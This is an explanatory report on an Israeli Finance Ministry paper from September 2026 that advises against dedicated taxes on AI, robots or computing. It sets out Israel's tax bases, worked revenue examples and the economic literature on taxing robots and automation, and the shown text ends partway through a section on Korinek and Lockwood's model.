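# The Israeli Finance Ministry Paper Against Taxing AI

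## How the paper came about and the tax terms it uses

On September 29, 2026, Shmuel Abramzon, the chief economist of Israel's Finance Ministry, advised Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich not to create special taxes on robots, computing or AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision). Abramzon's team judged that such taxes would do far more harm than good. The team also warned that AI could reduce the state's income by eliminating jobs and moving high-tech profits abroad.

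The advice consists of preliminary findings and recommendations on tax and AI ("the paper"). This account of it relies on press reports, not on the ministry's own text. Gad Lior (2026) first reported on the paper on the news site ynet the day it was delivered, in *האוצר נגד מס על בינה מלאכותית* ("The Treasury against a tax on artificial intelligence"). A week later, Assaf Zagrizak (2026) published a longer report in the business daily Globes, *תוכנית האוצר* ("The Treasury's plan"). The Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il summarized the Globes report the same morning in *Минфин Израиля подготовил налоговый план для смягчения последствий ИИ-революции* (2026).

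### From the minister's request to the paper

The work began when Smotrich asked ministry staff for a professional review of tax policy as AI tools spread through the labor market. Lior says only that the request came in "recent months". *מתחת לרדאר* ("Under the radar") (Zagrizak, 2026) reports that by July 13 the ministry was preparing for a scenario in which tax revenue falls dramatically, amid layoffs and disappearing posts in high-tech. The experts in that article were already discussing a higher tax on capital, and perhaps on companies.

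Also in July, the ministry invited the public to submit proposals on tax policy for the age of AI. NEWSru.co.il reports that most respondents expected inequality to grow because productivity gains would go mainly to highly skilled and well-paid workers. This majority is weak evidence of what economists in general expect, because an open call attracts people who already have a view or an interest to defend.

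Abramzon, the ministry's chief economist and head of state revenue, led the staff work and consulted people inside and outside government. Abramzon advised against an AI tax and also heads the department that publishes the annual report on what the state collects. The team delivered its findings on September 29.

The two main press accounts emphasized different parts of the same advice. Lior's headline was that the ministry opposed a tax on AI. Zagrizak's, on October 6, was that the ministry had a plan for a property tax, a tax on luxury goods and a "Netflix tax", meaning value-added tax on digital services from abroad. Both are fair, since Abramzon's team rejected a tax on AI and, expecting revenue to fall, suggested raising other taxes.

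### Staff advice, with no force of its own

The paper does not bind the minister or the Knesset, Israel's parliament. For a recommended tax rise to take effect, the minister has to adopt it, the government has to approve it, and the Knesset has to pass it, usually alongside a budget.

Earlier work from Abramzon's department shows how such papers are used. In the spring of 2024, just as officials began looking for money for the 2025 budget, the department released studies of car importers' profits, ultra-Orthodox boys' schooling and tax breaks, all within a month. Globes' *Chief economist signals where budget ax will fall* described them as groundwork that gave officials evidence to justify painful measures later. Globes also doubted that the measures would survive the coalition's politics, noting that the ministry had already tried and failed to abolish the VAT exemption for fruit and vegetables.

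Those 2024 studies contained no recommendations. The 2026 paper includes them because the minister had asked for advice. The tax rises it recommends need a government willing to propose them and a majority to vote for them, whereas following its advice against an AI tax requires no action.

NEWSru.co.il expected the interim findings to go to the next government because an election was near. The Jerusalem Post's *Finance Ministry austerity plan revealed* reported that Israel still had no new government when officials started on the 2027–2028 budget. *תוכנית האוצר לגביית מס של 40 מיליארד שקל* ("The Treasury's plan to collect 40 billion shekels in tax"; Lior, 2026) reported that on November 25 the ministry was drafting a plan to raise revenue for the incoming government. The paper therefore remained preliminary advice to a minister in an outgoing government.

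The lawyer Nimrod Sapir (2026), an early reader of the paper, thought the ministry was right to start early, but pointed out in *מהפכת ה-AI ומערכת המס* ("The AI revolution and the tax system") that AI affects state revenue only indirectly. Firms first change whom they employ and what they buy, and then state revenue changes. How much it changes depends on what Israel taxes and how heavily.

### How Israel taxes wages, profits and spending

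The main rates in 2026 are these:

| What Israel taxes | Who formally pays | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, through income tax | Employee | 10% to 47%, rising in steps, and 50% on very high incomes with a surtax |
| Wages, through national insurance and health contributions | Employee and employer | Employee: 4.27% on the lower part of the wage, 12.17% above it. Employer: 4.51% and 7.6%. Both stop at a ceiling |
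| Company profits | Company | 23%, with lower rates for qualifying technology companies |
| Dividends | Shareholder | 25%, or 30% for someone who owns a tenth or more of the company, plus surtax on high incomes |
| Consumption | Buyer, through the seller | 18% value-added tax (VAT), with some exemptions |

Each income tax rate applies only to the income inside its bracket, so a raise never lowers take-home pay. National insurance finances pensions and benefits, and employers add their own contribution on top of the wage.

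VAT is a tax on spending. A business charges it to customers and generally gets back what it paid on its own purchases, so the final consumer bears the tax. The rate rose from 17% to 18% in January 2025. ynetnews' *New year, new taxes?* reported that it stayed there in 2026, although Smotrich had promised to bring it back down. In June 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Smotrich, through an adviser, to reconsider a cut to 17%. According to Oren Dori's *כלכלת בחירות?* ("Election economics?", 2026), ministry officials thought a cut was unlikely before the election.

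A *tax base* is the wages, profits, spending or property on which a state charges a tax. If a bank replaces a hundred Israeli clerks with software, the base for national insurance shrinks by the clerks' wages, even if the bank earns more.

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows why this worries a finance ministry. Suppose the last 1,000 shekels of an employee's monthly pay fall in the 31% income tax bracket and above the threshold for full national insurance. The employee pays 310 shekels in income tax and 122 in contributions, and the employer pays another 76 on top of the salary. The state collects about 508 of the 1,076 shekels the employer spends.

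Now suppose the employer buys an AI service from abroad that does the same work for 400 shekels. The other 676 become profit, and company tax takes 155. If the company pays out the rest to an owner with a large stake, dividend tax brings in another 156. The state then collects about 310 shekels instead of 508, although the company is better off. The real loss could be smaller, since the employee may find other work and pay tax on that income. It could also be larger if the company passes its savings on to customers in other countries.

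Economists measure the same shift across a whole economy with the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If workers' income drops from 55 of every 100 shekels to 50, the labor share has fallen from 55% to 50%. NEWSru.co.il reports that Abramzon's team expects the labor share to fall in the short and medium term, and the tax base to erode with it, because Israel taxes labor more heavily than capital.

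Whether income counts as labor or capital income depends partly on the law. Many high-tech employees receive part of their pay as stock options, and the tax depends on whether the law treats the gain as salary or as investment income. Globes' *Tax Authority targets tech employee stock options* (2026) describes a change under discussion in August 2026 that would tax part of the options as work income, at the employee's top rate, and later increases in value at 25%.

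On paper the employer pays the 76 shekels, but an employer who knows about the charge may offer a lower wage to make up for it, and then the worker bears the tax. Economists call the question of who ends up bearing a tax, whoever formally pays it, its *incidence*. Incidence matters just as much for AI. If a factory pays a tax on its robots and raises its prices by the same amount, its customers bear the robot tax.

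### Profits that wait and profits that move

In the example above, the state collected its last 156 shekels only because the company paid a dividend. The owner could have left the money in the company and delayed that tax, perhaps for decades. Tax officials use the term *trapped profits* for profits that a company keeps instead of distributing, which delays the owners' tax on dividends. For example, a consultant might bill clients through a one-person company, draw a small salary and leave the rest in the company's account.

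Multinationals present a different problem, *profit shifting*, which means reporting profit in a country other than the one where the work behind it was done. If a multinational's engineers in Haifa write a program and it records the income at an Irish subsidiary that owns the copyright, it has shifted profit out of Israel.

Much of the multinational research in Israel takes place in *cost-plus R&D centers*, local units whose taxable profit is a fixed percentage of their costs. A center that spends 100 million shekels a year with a markup of 10% reports a profit of 10 million, whether its inventions earn the parent company billions or nothing. This arrangement gives Israel a steady tax base in ordinary times, but AI could shrink that base even if companies move nothing abroad. If AI lets the center employ fewer engineers and its costs drop to 60 million shekels, its taxable profit drops to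 6 million, even if it produces as much as before.

Companies negotiate the markup with tax authorities. According to EY's *Israeli tax reform aims to accelerate growth in high-tech sector* (2025), a reform that the ministry announced in November 2025 included guidance for R&D centers on transfer pricing (the prices that parts of one group charge each other).

The *global minimum tax*, an international agreement, limits how far countries can compete for these companies. It requires large multinationals to pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a group pays only 12% on its Israeli profits, a top-up tax adds roughly the missing three points, which another country may charge if Israel does not. Israel planned to introduce its own top-up tax in 2026, according to Regfollower (2025), and the ministry drafted refundable tax credits for research to keep the country attractive. The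 agreement allows Israel to charge more than the minimum, but Abramzon's team advised against taxing companies above the level customary worldwide under it.

### The machine, the computing and the service

The taxes described so far apply to a business whether or not it uses AI. A *dedicated AI tax* is a tax that a state charges specifically on AI agents, robots or computing, on top of those general taxes. A yearly fee for every robot in a warehouse would be a dedicated AI tax, but the 23% tax on an AI company's profits and the VAT on a family's chatbot subscription are general taxes.

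People who propose taxing AI often mean quite different things. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a catalog from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in the United States, sorts the proposals partly by who would pay, which is a good way to tell them apart.

A tax on the machine, the classic robot tax, falls on the employer who uses it, as in the warehouse example. It is easier to picture for a robot arm than for an AI agent, because a company can run one copy of a program in the morning and a thousand in the afternoon, and a tax inspector would have to decide how many agents to count.

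A tax on computing applies to the hardware or to its use. An importer might pay a charge on each AI chip, or a cloud company might pay one on each hour of processor time. Tax inspectors can count chips and hours, but the same chips can also be used to forecast the weather or search for new drugs, and the tax would apply to that work as well as to software that replaces a clerk.

The third possibility is to tax the AI service that someone buys, for instance through the token tax that Ramzanali lists. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Many AI companies bill by them, so a law firm might pay a small charge on every million tokens it uses. It matters who is buying, because the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood insist in *The future of tax policy* (2026) on separating final services from productive investment. A family that pays for an AI tutor is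 buying a final service, while the law firm is buying an input for something it will sell.

In this vocabulary, a *compute tax* is a dedicated AI tax on chips, processing time or the amount of AI output bought. The charges on the cloud company's processor hours and the law firm's tokens are compute taxes, but the fee on the warehouse robot is not.

The meaning of the advice depends on what counts as a tax on AI. Ramzanali counts a tax on data centers' electricity as a way to tax AI. Abramzon's team rejected a tax on computing but, as NEWSru.co.il reports, suggested considering charges on the energy and land that data centers need, which might seem much the same as a computing tax to someone building a data center in Israel.

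Israel's ability to tax AI also depends on where the hardware is. Israel can tax a robot in an Israeli warehouse or a chip in an Israeli data center. If a Tel Aviv law firm uses a model that runs on chips in Virginia, Israel cannot tax the chips, and a dedicated tax could apply only to the firm's purchase of the service.

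## What the paper warns of and what it recommends

Abramzon's team began by reviewing the main predictions of how AI will affect the economy and, as Lior reports, stressed how uncertain they are. The advice therefore has to hold up in very different scenarios, from one in which Israelis grow richer with little disruption to one in which many can no longer find work.

### Old jobs, new jobs and the time between

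The team found some reassurance in past technological revolutions, which raised productivity without causing mass unemployment, according to NEWSru.co.il's summary. The ministry worries most about the time between old jobs disappearing and new ones appearing. A company can lay off its translators in a month, but a new occupation that needs their skills may take years to develop. Unemployment could rise in the meantime, even if the economy eventually settles into a new balance. The state would then collect less income tax and pay more in benefits, and it would have to borrow or raise other taxes until people found work again.

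In the optimistic scenario, productivity rises without serious upheaval in the labor market. The pessimistic scenario combines the concentration of capital in a few hands with structural unemployment, which lasts even when the economy is growing because people out of work lack the skills employers want. Neither scenario has a published probability, though the right response depends on how likely each one is. A government that gives the pessimistic scenario a 5% chance can wait for data, while one that gives it a 50% chance would want new taxes ready in advance.

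There is also dispute over how good the machines that replace workers will be. They could raise growth across the whole economy, or they could be what the summary calls "mediocre technologies", good enough to replace workers but not productive enough to add much growth. An example would be an automated phone line that saves a bank a little money but keeps its customers on hold.

The state fares worst when the technology is mediocre and saves the employer little. In the earlier example, where a foreign AI service costing 400 shekels replaced 1,076 shekels of labor costs, the state still collected about 310 shekels. If the service costs 1,000 shekels, the employer saves only 76 by switching, and the state collects about 35 shekels, down from 508 when the employee did the work. An 8% tax on the service would make it cheaper to keep the employee. The case for a dedicated AI tax is therefore stronger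 when the technology is mediocre than when it is excellent, yet Lior describes the team's advice against such a tax as unequivocal.

### What the public expected

Without the number of respondents or their occupations, the majority that predicted growing inequality in the July submissions could be 20 people or 2,000.

Officials can still learn from individual submissions, though they cannot judge how likely an outcome is by counting them. An accountant can explain how clients would rearrange their affairs to avoid a new tax, and a founder can describe what would make a startup register abroad. Officials can check each claim, even if few people make it.

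If skilled workers do gain the most, as these respondents expected, the treasury would do fairly well, because the state takes up to half of each additional shekel that a highly paid employee earns. If the gains go instead to owners who leave the profits in their companies, as could happen in the pessimistic scenario, the state at first collects only the 23% company tax. Two economies with the same level of inequality could therefore raise very different amounts of tax. Skilled workers may not gain the most, however, since Zagrizak's July article described layoffs in high-tech, where many of them work.

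Inequality could also grow between countries, according to NEWSru.co.il. The corporations that control intellectual property and other scarce AI resources are mostly in the United States and China. A small country such as Israel has to work out which part of the business it can win and how much of the profit it would get.

### Fewer wages to tax

The team identified three ways AI could reduce tax revenue: a smaller base of taxed wages, high-tech profits moving abroad, and difficulty staying competitive and raising productivity. Lior and NEWSru.co.il report these warnings without giving an amount in shekels for any of them.

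The warning about wages covers at least the short and medium term. Lior mentions three possible causes: employers eliminate jobs, wages stagnate, or companies replace local workers with digital services from abroad. Stagnation is the hardest to notice because it does not raise unemployment. Employers could use AI to avoid giving raises without cutting jobs, and the state's tax revenue from wages would stop growing while its spending on pensions and hospitals continued to rise.

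The team's premise that Israel taxes labor more heavily than capital holds for profits a company keeps, but much less for profits it pays out. In the example above, the state takes about 47% of what the employer spends on the employee's last 1,000 shekels of pay. It takes about 46%, in combined company and dividend tax, of a profit distributed to an owner with a large stake. Nearly all of the loss in the 400-shekel case comes from the money paid to the foreign supplier, on which Israel collects nothing.

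The danger to revenue therefore depends less on a general shift from labor to capital than on how much Israeli companies spend on foreign AI and how long owners leave profits in their companies. The team's proposals address undistributed profits more directly than spending on foreign AI. The team wants to encourage companies to distribute these profits, but businesses would pay no extra tax on the AI they buy from abroad.

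### Profits that follow the computing

The team also feared that multinationals would shift the profits they now attribute to research in Israel. According to Lior, these could go to the companies' home countries and to countries with more advanced AI infrastructure, mainly the United States.

International tax rules roughly link a group's profit to the places where it does valuable work and bears risk. If engineers in Haifa design a chip, Israel has a claim to part of the profit from it. But if a model running in Oregon does most of the design, the parent company can argue that most of the value came from Oregon, and it may not need to move any employees to do so.

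Cost-plus R&D centers could also lose taxable profit. NEWSru.co.il reports the ministry's concern that research will need fewer people, so multinationals will attribute less profit to their Israeli centers. In the earlier example, a center whose costs fell by 40 million shekels had 4 million less in taxable profit. If the center itself pays 40 million for AI, its costs return to 100 million and its profit to 10 million, provided that its agreement with the Tax Authority applies the markup to AI bills. If the parent company pays the bill in California, Israel loses the 4 million of taxable profit.

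Even so, the state collects much more tax from the engineers' wages than from the center's profit. At 23%, company tax on a profit of 10 million shekels is 2.3 million. If the center spends 70 million on salaries and the state takes a third, the state collects about 23 million, ten times as much. Profit shifting is a greater danger with Israeli companies that own valuable software and could transfer it abroad. Israel taxes the whole profit of such a company, but after a transfer it could tax only a markup on the cost of the company's local engineers.

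### Staying competitive

The warning about competitiveness is the least specific of the three. The team expected Israel to struggle to stay competitive and keep raising productivity, and judged that a globally competitive business environment, including competitive taxes, becomes even more critical in the age of AI. If foreign companies cut their costs with AI and Israeli exporters do not, the exporters lose orders, and Israel has less in wages and profits to tax.

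This warning is in tension with the one about wages. Israeli companies compete better if they adopt AI quickly, but some of their employees may then lose their jobs sooner. Abramzon's team chose to leave companies free to adopt AI, rather than try to slow them with a tax, and to look for the missing revenue elsewhere. Most of the team's recommendations follow from that choice.

### The advice against a dedicated AI tax

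Lior reports that the team thought a dedicated AI tax would do far more harm than good because it could damage the economy's sources of growth and hinder technological development and the founding and expansion of Israeli AI companies.

The press accounts give no estimate of the harm or the benefit, so the conclusion that the harm is far greater is a professional judgment. A full comparison would weigh the tax revenue and the jobs preserved against the investment and growth that Israel gave up. The conclusion may well be right, but without such estimates nobody can check it as they would a revenue forecast.

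The reasons also fit some companies better than others. A startup that sells software around the world can hire its next engineers in Lisbon, so a tax on its computing could easily push its growth abroad. A bank that replaces clerks with AI agents cannot take its Israeli customers abroad. A tax on its agents would raise its costs and probably its fees, and might delay a useful technology, but it would not drive the bank out of the country. The argument about founding new companies has little bearing on the bank, although the bank is a more typical case of the job losses the ministry fears.

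A tax limited to companies such as the bank would be hard to administer. Officials would have to decide which software counts as an AI agent and which companies have to pay. They would also have to distinguish programs that replace a clerk from programs that help a clerk work faster, and the same product often does both.

The US government might also object, a reason Lior does not list. ynetnews' *Taxes* page includes a June 2026 report that President Donald Trump had threatened 100% tariffs on any European country that put a digital services tax on American technology companies. The threat does not cover Israel, but an Israeli tax on AI services would fall largely on customers of the same companies, and Israel could hardly count on a milder reaction.

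### Charges on energy and land

According to NEWSru.co.il's summary, the team wants Israel to forgo any special tax on AI resources, as well as taxes on robots, agents and computing power. It would still consider charges on data centers' energy and land, which are scarce resources that the industry needs.

These two positions can be compatible. A compute tax makes every hour of processing more expensive, whatever the computer is doing, while a charge on land or electricity makes the owner of a data center pay for something that other people can then no longer use. In June, NEWSru.co.il reported in *Минфин Израиля хочет обложить дата-центры спецналогом* (2026) that developers had asked to connect data centers with a total capacity of 6 gigawatts, or 30% of Israel's peak electricity consumption. The ministry already wanted a special tax on data centers at that time.

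The size of such a charge and who else pays it determine whether it differs in practice from a compute tax. A data center that pays what its power lines and grid capacity cost, on the same terms as a desalination plant, is paying a price rather than a tax. But if only data centers pay, and they pay more than they cost others, the charge works as a tax on computing done in Israel. Companies could avoid it by using computers abroad, as they could with a tax on chips.

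A high charge would also conflict with two of the team's other aims. The team wanted businesses to have access to high-quality infrastructure, and it feared that profits would move to countries with better AI infrastructure than Israel's. If the charge led a developer to build in Cyprus instead, Israel would save electricity but weaken its claim to profits from work that AI does. The accounts mention no rate, so it is unclear how serious this conflict is.

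### Keeping companies and their property in Israel

The press accounts differ on how high the team thinks company tax should be. Lior writes of preserving a company tax no higher than is customary abroad, which suggests that the team was content with roughly the present rate. NEWSru.co.il refers to the level accepted under the global minimum tax. That minimum is 15% and Israel's ordinary rate is 23%, so a literal reading would mean a large tax cut for most companies. Lior's version is more plausible in a paper about falling revenue. For the large multinationals subject to the minimum, the advice probably means that Israel should not add a special burden on top of the agreed system.

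The team also wanted to give businesses that rely on AI more certainty about how the Tax Authority will treat them. An R&D center, for instance, would want to know whether its markup applies to AI bills before it decides which part of the group should pay them. This recommendation continues existing policy. The Israel Innovation Authority's *tax reform 2025* (2025) says the high-tech reform of November 2025 also aimed to increase certainty, remove barriers to investment and bring Israeli high-tech professionals back quickly from abroad. Certainty costs the state little, but it does not settle how much tax a company should pay.

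A separate group is working on tax incentives for registering companies and intellectual property in Israel. If Israeli founders register their company in Delaware and give it the rights to their software, Israel can tax the local subsidiary that employs the engineers, often on a cost-plus basis, but the profit from the software goes to the American parent. If an Israeli company owns the software, Israel can tax that profit as well.

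A single company can bring the treasury a lot of tax. In March 2026, as Google completed its $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz, Israel was collecting about $2.5 billion in tax from Wiz's founders, according to ynetnews. A country's right to tax founders' gains from such a sale depends mainly on where they are tax residents. The tax on a company's yearly profits depends more on where the company is and who owns its intellectual property, and the group hopes to influence both.

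Incentives cost money too. In April 2026 the Knesset approved tax credits for research, with larger ones for companies in outlying regions and for major technology companies, ynetnews reported. The state loses revenue on every company that would have stayed anyway and gains only from those that the incentive persuades. The group's proposals would increase revenue only if the gains exceeded the losses, and the accounts give no estimate of either. Lior adds that the team wanted Israel to join international efforts to prevent income shifting. Cooperation would help, because a country acting alone has to keep outbidding the others.

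### Higher taxes on things other than work

The team preferred to make up for a smaller base of taxed wages by raising taxes that do not fall on labor. Lior names vacant land, consumption and undistributed profits, which companies should be encouraged to pay out. Zagrizak's summary puts more emphasis on capital and luxury goods. None of these suggestions, including the "Netflix tax", has a reported rate or expected yield.

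The list is consistent with the advice on company tax. Companies can choose where to register new subsidiaries, but land cannot be moved, and most households shop where they live. Taxes on capital can follow the same logic if they apply to owners who live in Israel rather than to the companies they invest in. The wealthiest owners are an exception, since they can move abroad.

The accounts differ on how firm the plan is. In Lior's account, the team describes which taxes Israel should prefer if the tax base erodes, which may never happen. NEWSru.co.il writes that the ministry intends to initiate higher taxes on capital, which would mean raising taxes before anyone had measured the damage from AI.

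Some of these preferences also have reasons unrelated to AI. Two weeks before the team delivered the paper, Abramzon argued in the Globes interview *הכלכלן הראשי קורא לקצץ בהטבות מס* ("The chief economist calls for cutting tax benefits", 2026) that high savings could hold back growth. Abramzon wanted smaller tax breaks for savers and expected the state to collect more tax from consumption as a result. Readers could accept or reject that argument whatever they think of the warnings about AI.

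Meanwhile, Israel was raising the tax on work. Ynetnews reported that the budget lawmakers were debating in January 2026 froze the income tax brackets. When brackets are frozen and wages rise with prices, more of each salary falls into the higher brackets, so employees pay a larger share of their income in tax even though their pay before tax buys no more than it did.

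## What economic theory says about taxing robots, AI and computing

Economists have had an answer to Smotrich's question since 1971, when Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn and buy but not the things firms use in production. Those things include robots, chips and business subscriptions to AI services, so the ministry's advice against a dedicated AI tax follows where those conditions hold. No real country meets all of them. Since 2017 several economists have calculated how large a tax the exceptions would justify, and most of their estimates are below 10%.

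### Why governments leave production inputs alone

If a bakery can slice its bread with a machine that costs 60 shekels a day or a worker who costs 70, it uses the machine. A 15-shekel tax on the machine raises its cost to 75, so the bakery hires the worker instead. The state collects nothing, and the country wastes 10 shekels' worth of resources by spending 70 on a job it could have done for 60. A tax on bread avoids this waste because the bakery owes it either way, so it still picks the cheaper method.

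Israel's VAT already falls on final consumption rather than on business inputs. A law firm can reclaim the VAT it pays on software, so the tax doesn't affect whether it uses software or a paralegal. A dedicated AI tax that the firm could not reclaim would affect that choice.

According to Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018), the theorem's main condition is that the government can tax every input and output, each at its own rate. The theorem also assumes competitive markets with no untaxed monopoly profits. Each kind of labor counts as a separate input, so the government would have to be able to tax a bookkeeper and a plumber at different rates even if both earn 12,000 shekels a month. It could then let every accounting office use AI and share the gains by taxing the plumber a little more and the bookkeeper a lot less.

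Real income taxes depend mainly on how much people earn, whatever work they do. A government that cannot tax winners and losers separately can still try to change their pay before tax, which economists call *predistribution*. For example, if it taxes bookkeeping software, accounting offices will want more bookkeepers and pay them more. The tax wastes some output, as in the bakery, but it moves income toward people the government cannot single out through the income tax.

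Predistribution also makes ordinary redistribution less of a disincentive to work. Say a clerk earns 60 shekels an hour and a programmer earns 200. The clerk has to work 200 hours to earn 12,000 shekels, while the programmer has to work only 60. If the state is very generous to people who earn 12,000, some programmers will cut their hours to collect the same support. A robot tax that narrows the gap in hourly wages to 63 and 190 makes this a little less tempting, so the state can be a little more generous to clerks.

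A tax on machines can reduce wage inequality only if machines affect some wages more than others. If AI changed everyone's pay by the same percentage, taxing it would reduce output without making pay more equal.

### How large a robot tax the models support

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, built a model in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose one kind of work before their first job and cannot switch later, while robots become cheaper every decade. In the 2020 revision, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. The US tax system already taxed robots at an estimated 1.8% after its 2017 reform.

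The tax ends because it affects workers who can still choose their occupation. A 50-year-old routine worker can no longer retrain, so higher routine pay helps that worker without changing anyone's career. But a teenager who expects the government to prop up routine pay may skip the training for a better job. The government in the model therefore promises to help only the people who chose their occupation before automation arrived. It would be tempted to break that promise, because every later decade also has middle-aged routine workers who can no longer retrain. A real finance ministry that introduced a temporary robot tax would face the same temptation.

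Rebelo and colleagues reject the best-known argument for a robot tax, made by Bill Gates in 2017, that it would replace the revenue lost when robots take over people's jobs. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so they see no loss to replace. Their argument depends on the state's ability to tax the extra output. Abramzon's team expects the opposite for Israel, where profits could move abroad.

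Costinot and Werning avoided most assumptions about how robots and people work together. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derived a formula that needs only a few measurable quantities. In slightly simplified notation, the best tax rate is

t = ∫ τ(z) × [x(z) / R] × [εH(z) / (1 + εM(z))] × g(z) dz

Here z is a worker's place in the wage distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. At each place, τ is the income tax rate on an extra shekel and x is earnings. R is total spending on robots. The elasticities εH and εM measure how strongly people's working hours respond to pay, but only εM includes the effect of being richer. The last term, g, is the percentage by which 1% more robots widen the proportional gap between neighboring wages.

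As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose the income tax rate is 30% for everyone, total earnings are 100 times the spending on robots, both elasticities are 0.5, and g is 0.004. The best tax is then 0.3 × 100 × 0.33 × 0.004, or about 4%. If spending on robots were ten times as high and g stayed the same, the best tax would be only 0.4%, because the same harm to wages would be spread over ten times as much spending. This matters for AI because companies may soon spend far more on it than they ever spent on industrial robots.

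Costinot and Werning based their estimate on evidence of how industrial robots affected American wages. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reported the published result as a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The April 2022 draft gave a range of 3.78% to 6.42%, so the estimate is sensitive to choices that the economists revised. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The tax has no fixed end date, but it may fall as robots spread, even if inequality is rising, because each additional robot then affects wages less.

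Thuemmel notes that routine workers tend to earn middling wages, more than cleaners and carers but less than managers and engineers. A robot tax that raises routine pay narrows the gap with higher earners but widens the gap with lower earners, so in principle the best policy could be a subsidy. Calibrated to the United States, the model gives an optimal tax of 1.8% if people cannot change occupation, with a gain worth $21 per person per year, and 0.86% if they can, with a gain worth $9. The published version, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023), finds that a subsidy is best while robots are expensive and a tax becomes best as they get cheaper. However, most of the benefit comes from adjusting the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

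If the estimated gain of $9 per person held for Israel, its roughly ten million people would gain about $90 million a year. The cost of deciding what counts as a robot, auditing companies and arguing with them in court would reduce that gain. These models support the ministry's conclusion that a robot tax would do little good, but they do not show that a tax of 1% or 2% would do great harm.

Models of robot taxes such as Thuemmel's describe factory robots, whereas much of today's AI does office work. By Thuemmel's reasoning, AI that cut the pay of well-paid programmers but not of cleaners would narrow wage gaps, which would weaken the case for a tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models this kind of economy, with manual workers, cognitive workers, physical capital and AI. In the model, a government should start to tax AI when cognitive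 workers begin to consider manual jobs, as when accountants think about retraining as electricians. This may happen once AI can replace people across enough cognitive tasks.

### Workers who cannot borrow

In the models above, the government accepts some waste for the sake of equality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, found a reason to tax automation that holds even if the government does not value equality.

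Automation goes too fast when companies ignore how much more displaced workers need money now than later. A translator who loses a job to software, for example, might expect to earn a good wage again after three years of searching and retraining. It would be sensible to borrow against that wage, but banks seldom lend to people without work, so a shekel this year is worth much more to the translator than a shekel in three years. The company that bought the software weighs the same years at the ordinary market interest rate. It therefore automates quickly, even though waiting a little would cost it less than the delay would be worth to the translator.

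The best tax in Beraja and Zorzi's calculations starts at roughly 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. It slows automation considerably, so that the process takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.20%, which is equivalent to 30 shekels a month for a household that spends 15,000.

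The government could also pay the displaced workers directly. To help them as much as the tax does, it would need to give the average displaced worker about $20,000, spread over time. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that this would cost far more than the United States budgets for its program for workers displaced by trade. Their model already includes American unemployment benefits. A country that supported people better between jobs would have less reason to slow automation.

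Of these models, Beraja and Zorzi's comes closest to the ministry's own worry about the gap between old jobs and new ones. It is hard to reconcile with an unequivocal rejection of every dedicated AI tax. But the tax in their model applies only to technology that displaces workers, whereas a compute tax would also slow uses of AI that displace nobody.

### When the tax system already favors machines

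If the state taxes labor more heavily than machines, a company may replace an employee only because the machine is taxed less. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that US taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of the return to labor. On software and equipment, they took about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 reform. Roughly half of that decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

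The harm comes mostly from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call *so-so* automation, technology barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, like the "mediocre technologies" in NEWSru.co.il's summary. In the earlier example, an employee cost 1,076 shekels and took home 568, and the foreign AI service cost 1,000. If the employee finds equally productive work elsewhere, the switch makes the country 76 shekels richer. If the employee stays out of work, the country sends 1,000 shekels abroad and gains only the employee's free time, which is worth at most 568 shekels because the employee was willing to work for that amount. The country is then at least 432 shekels poorer, even though the employer saves 76 by switching.

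Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that, with US taxes as they were in the 2010s, the best automation tax is 10.15%, the highest rate in any of these main estimates. It would stop companies from automating a task unless they saved more than 10.15% of its cost. The 1,000-shekel service saves 7%, so the company would keep the employee, but a 400-shekel service saves 63%, so the company would still automate. In the model, the tax raises employment by 1.14% and the labor share by 1.93 percentage points.

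Acemoglu and colleagues do not think this is the best remedy. If the government could choose all its rates freely, it would tax labor at about 18% and capital at about 27%. Employment would rise by 4.02%, and companies would have no tax incentive to automate too much, so an automation tax would be unnecessary. Diamond and Mirrlees's result holds again once labor and capital are taxed at the right rates.

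The ministry likewise prefers to tax things other than work, but Israel's recent freeze on income tax brackets increases the tax on work. As long as cutting wage taxes is politically infeasible, the argument for an automation tax as a second-best remedy still has some merit in Israel.

The American rates do not apply directly to Israel. A company that rents AI by the month deducts the bill just as it deducts wages, so depreciation rules do not matter. Israel's tax system favors AI over employees because it taxes wages but not payments to foreign suppliers. This effect is strongest where an employee would otherwise have trouble finding work.

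### Which tax suits which stage of AI

In the robot-tax models, machines are tools in an economy where most people still live on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what happens when that stops being true. They distinguish the *normal return* on an investment, the minimum investors need to make it, from *rents*, anything above that. If investors need 8% to build a data center and it earns 20%, the state can tax the extra 12 points without stopping the project. A tax that cuts into the 8% would stop some data centers from being built.

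In stage 1, AI displaces labor, but people still do the consuming. Wages then become a poor source of revenue. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a state can raise from labor taxes, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where 1 − α is the labor share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 43% of output at a labor share of 55% and 40% at a labor share of 50%. At a labor share of 20% it is only 18%. These are theoretical maximums, well above what any government would want to collect, but they show that a modest fall in the labor share is manageable and a collapse is not.

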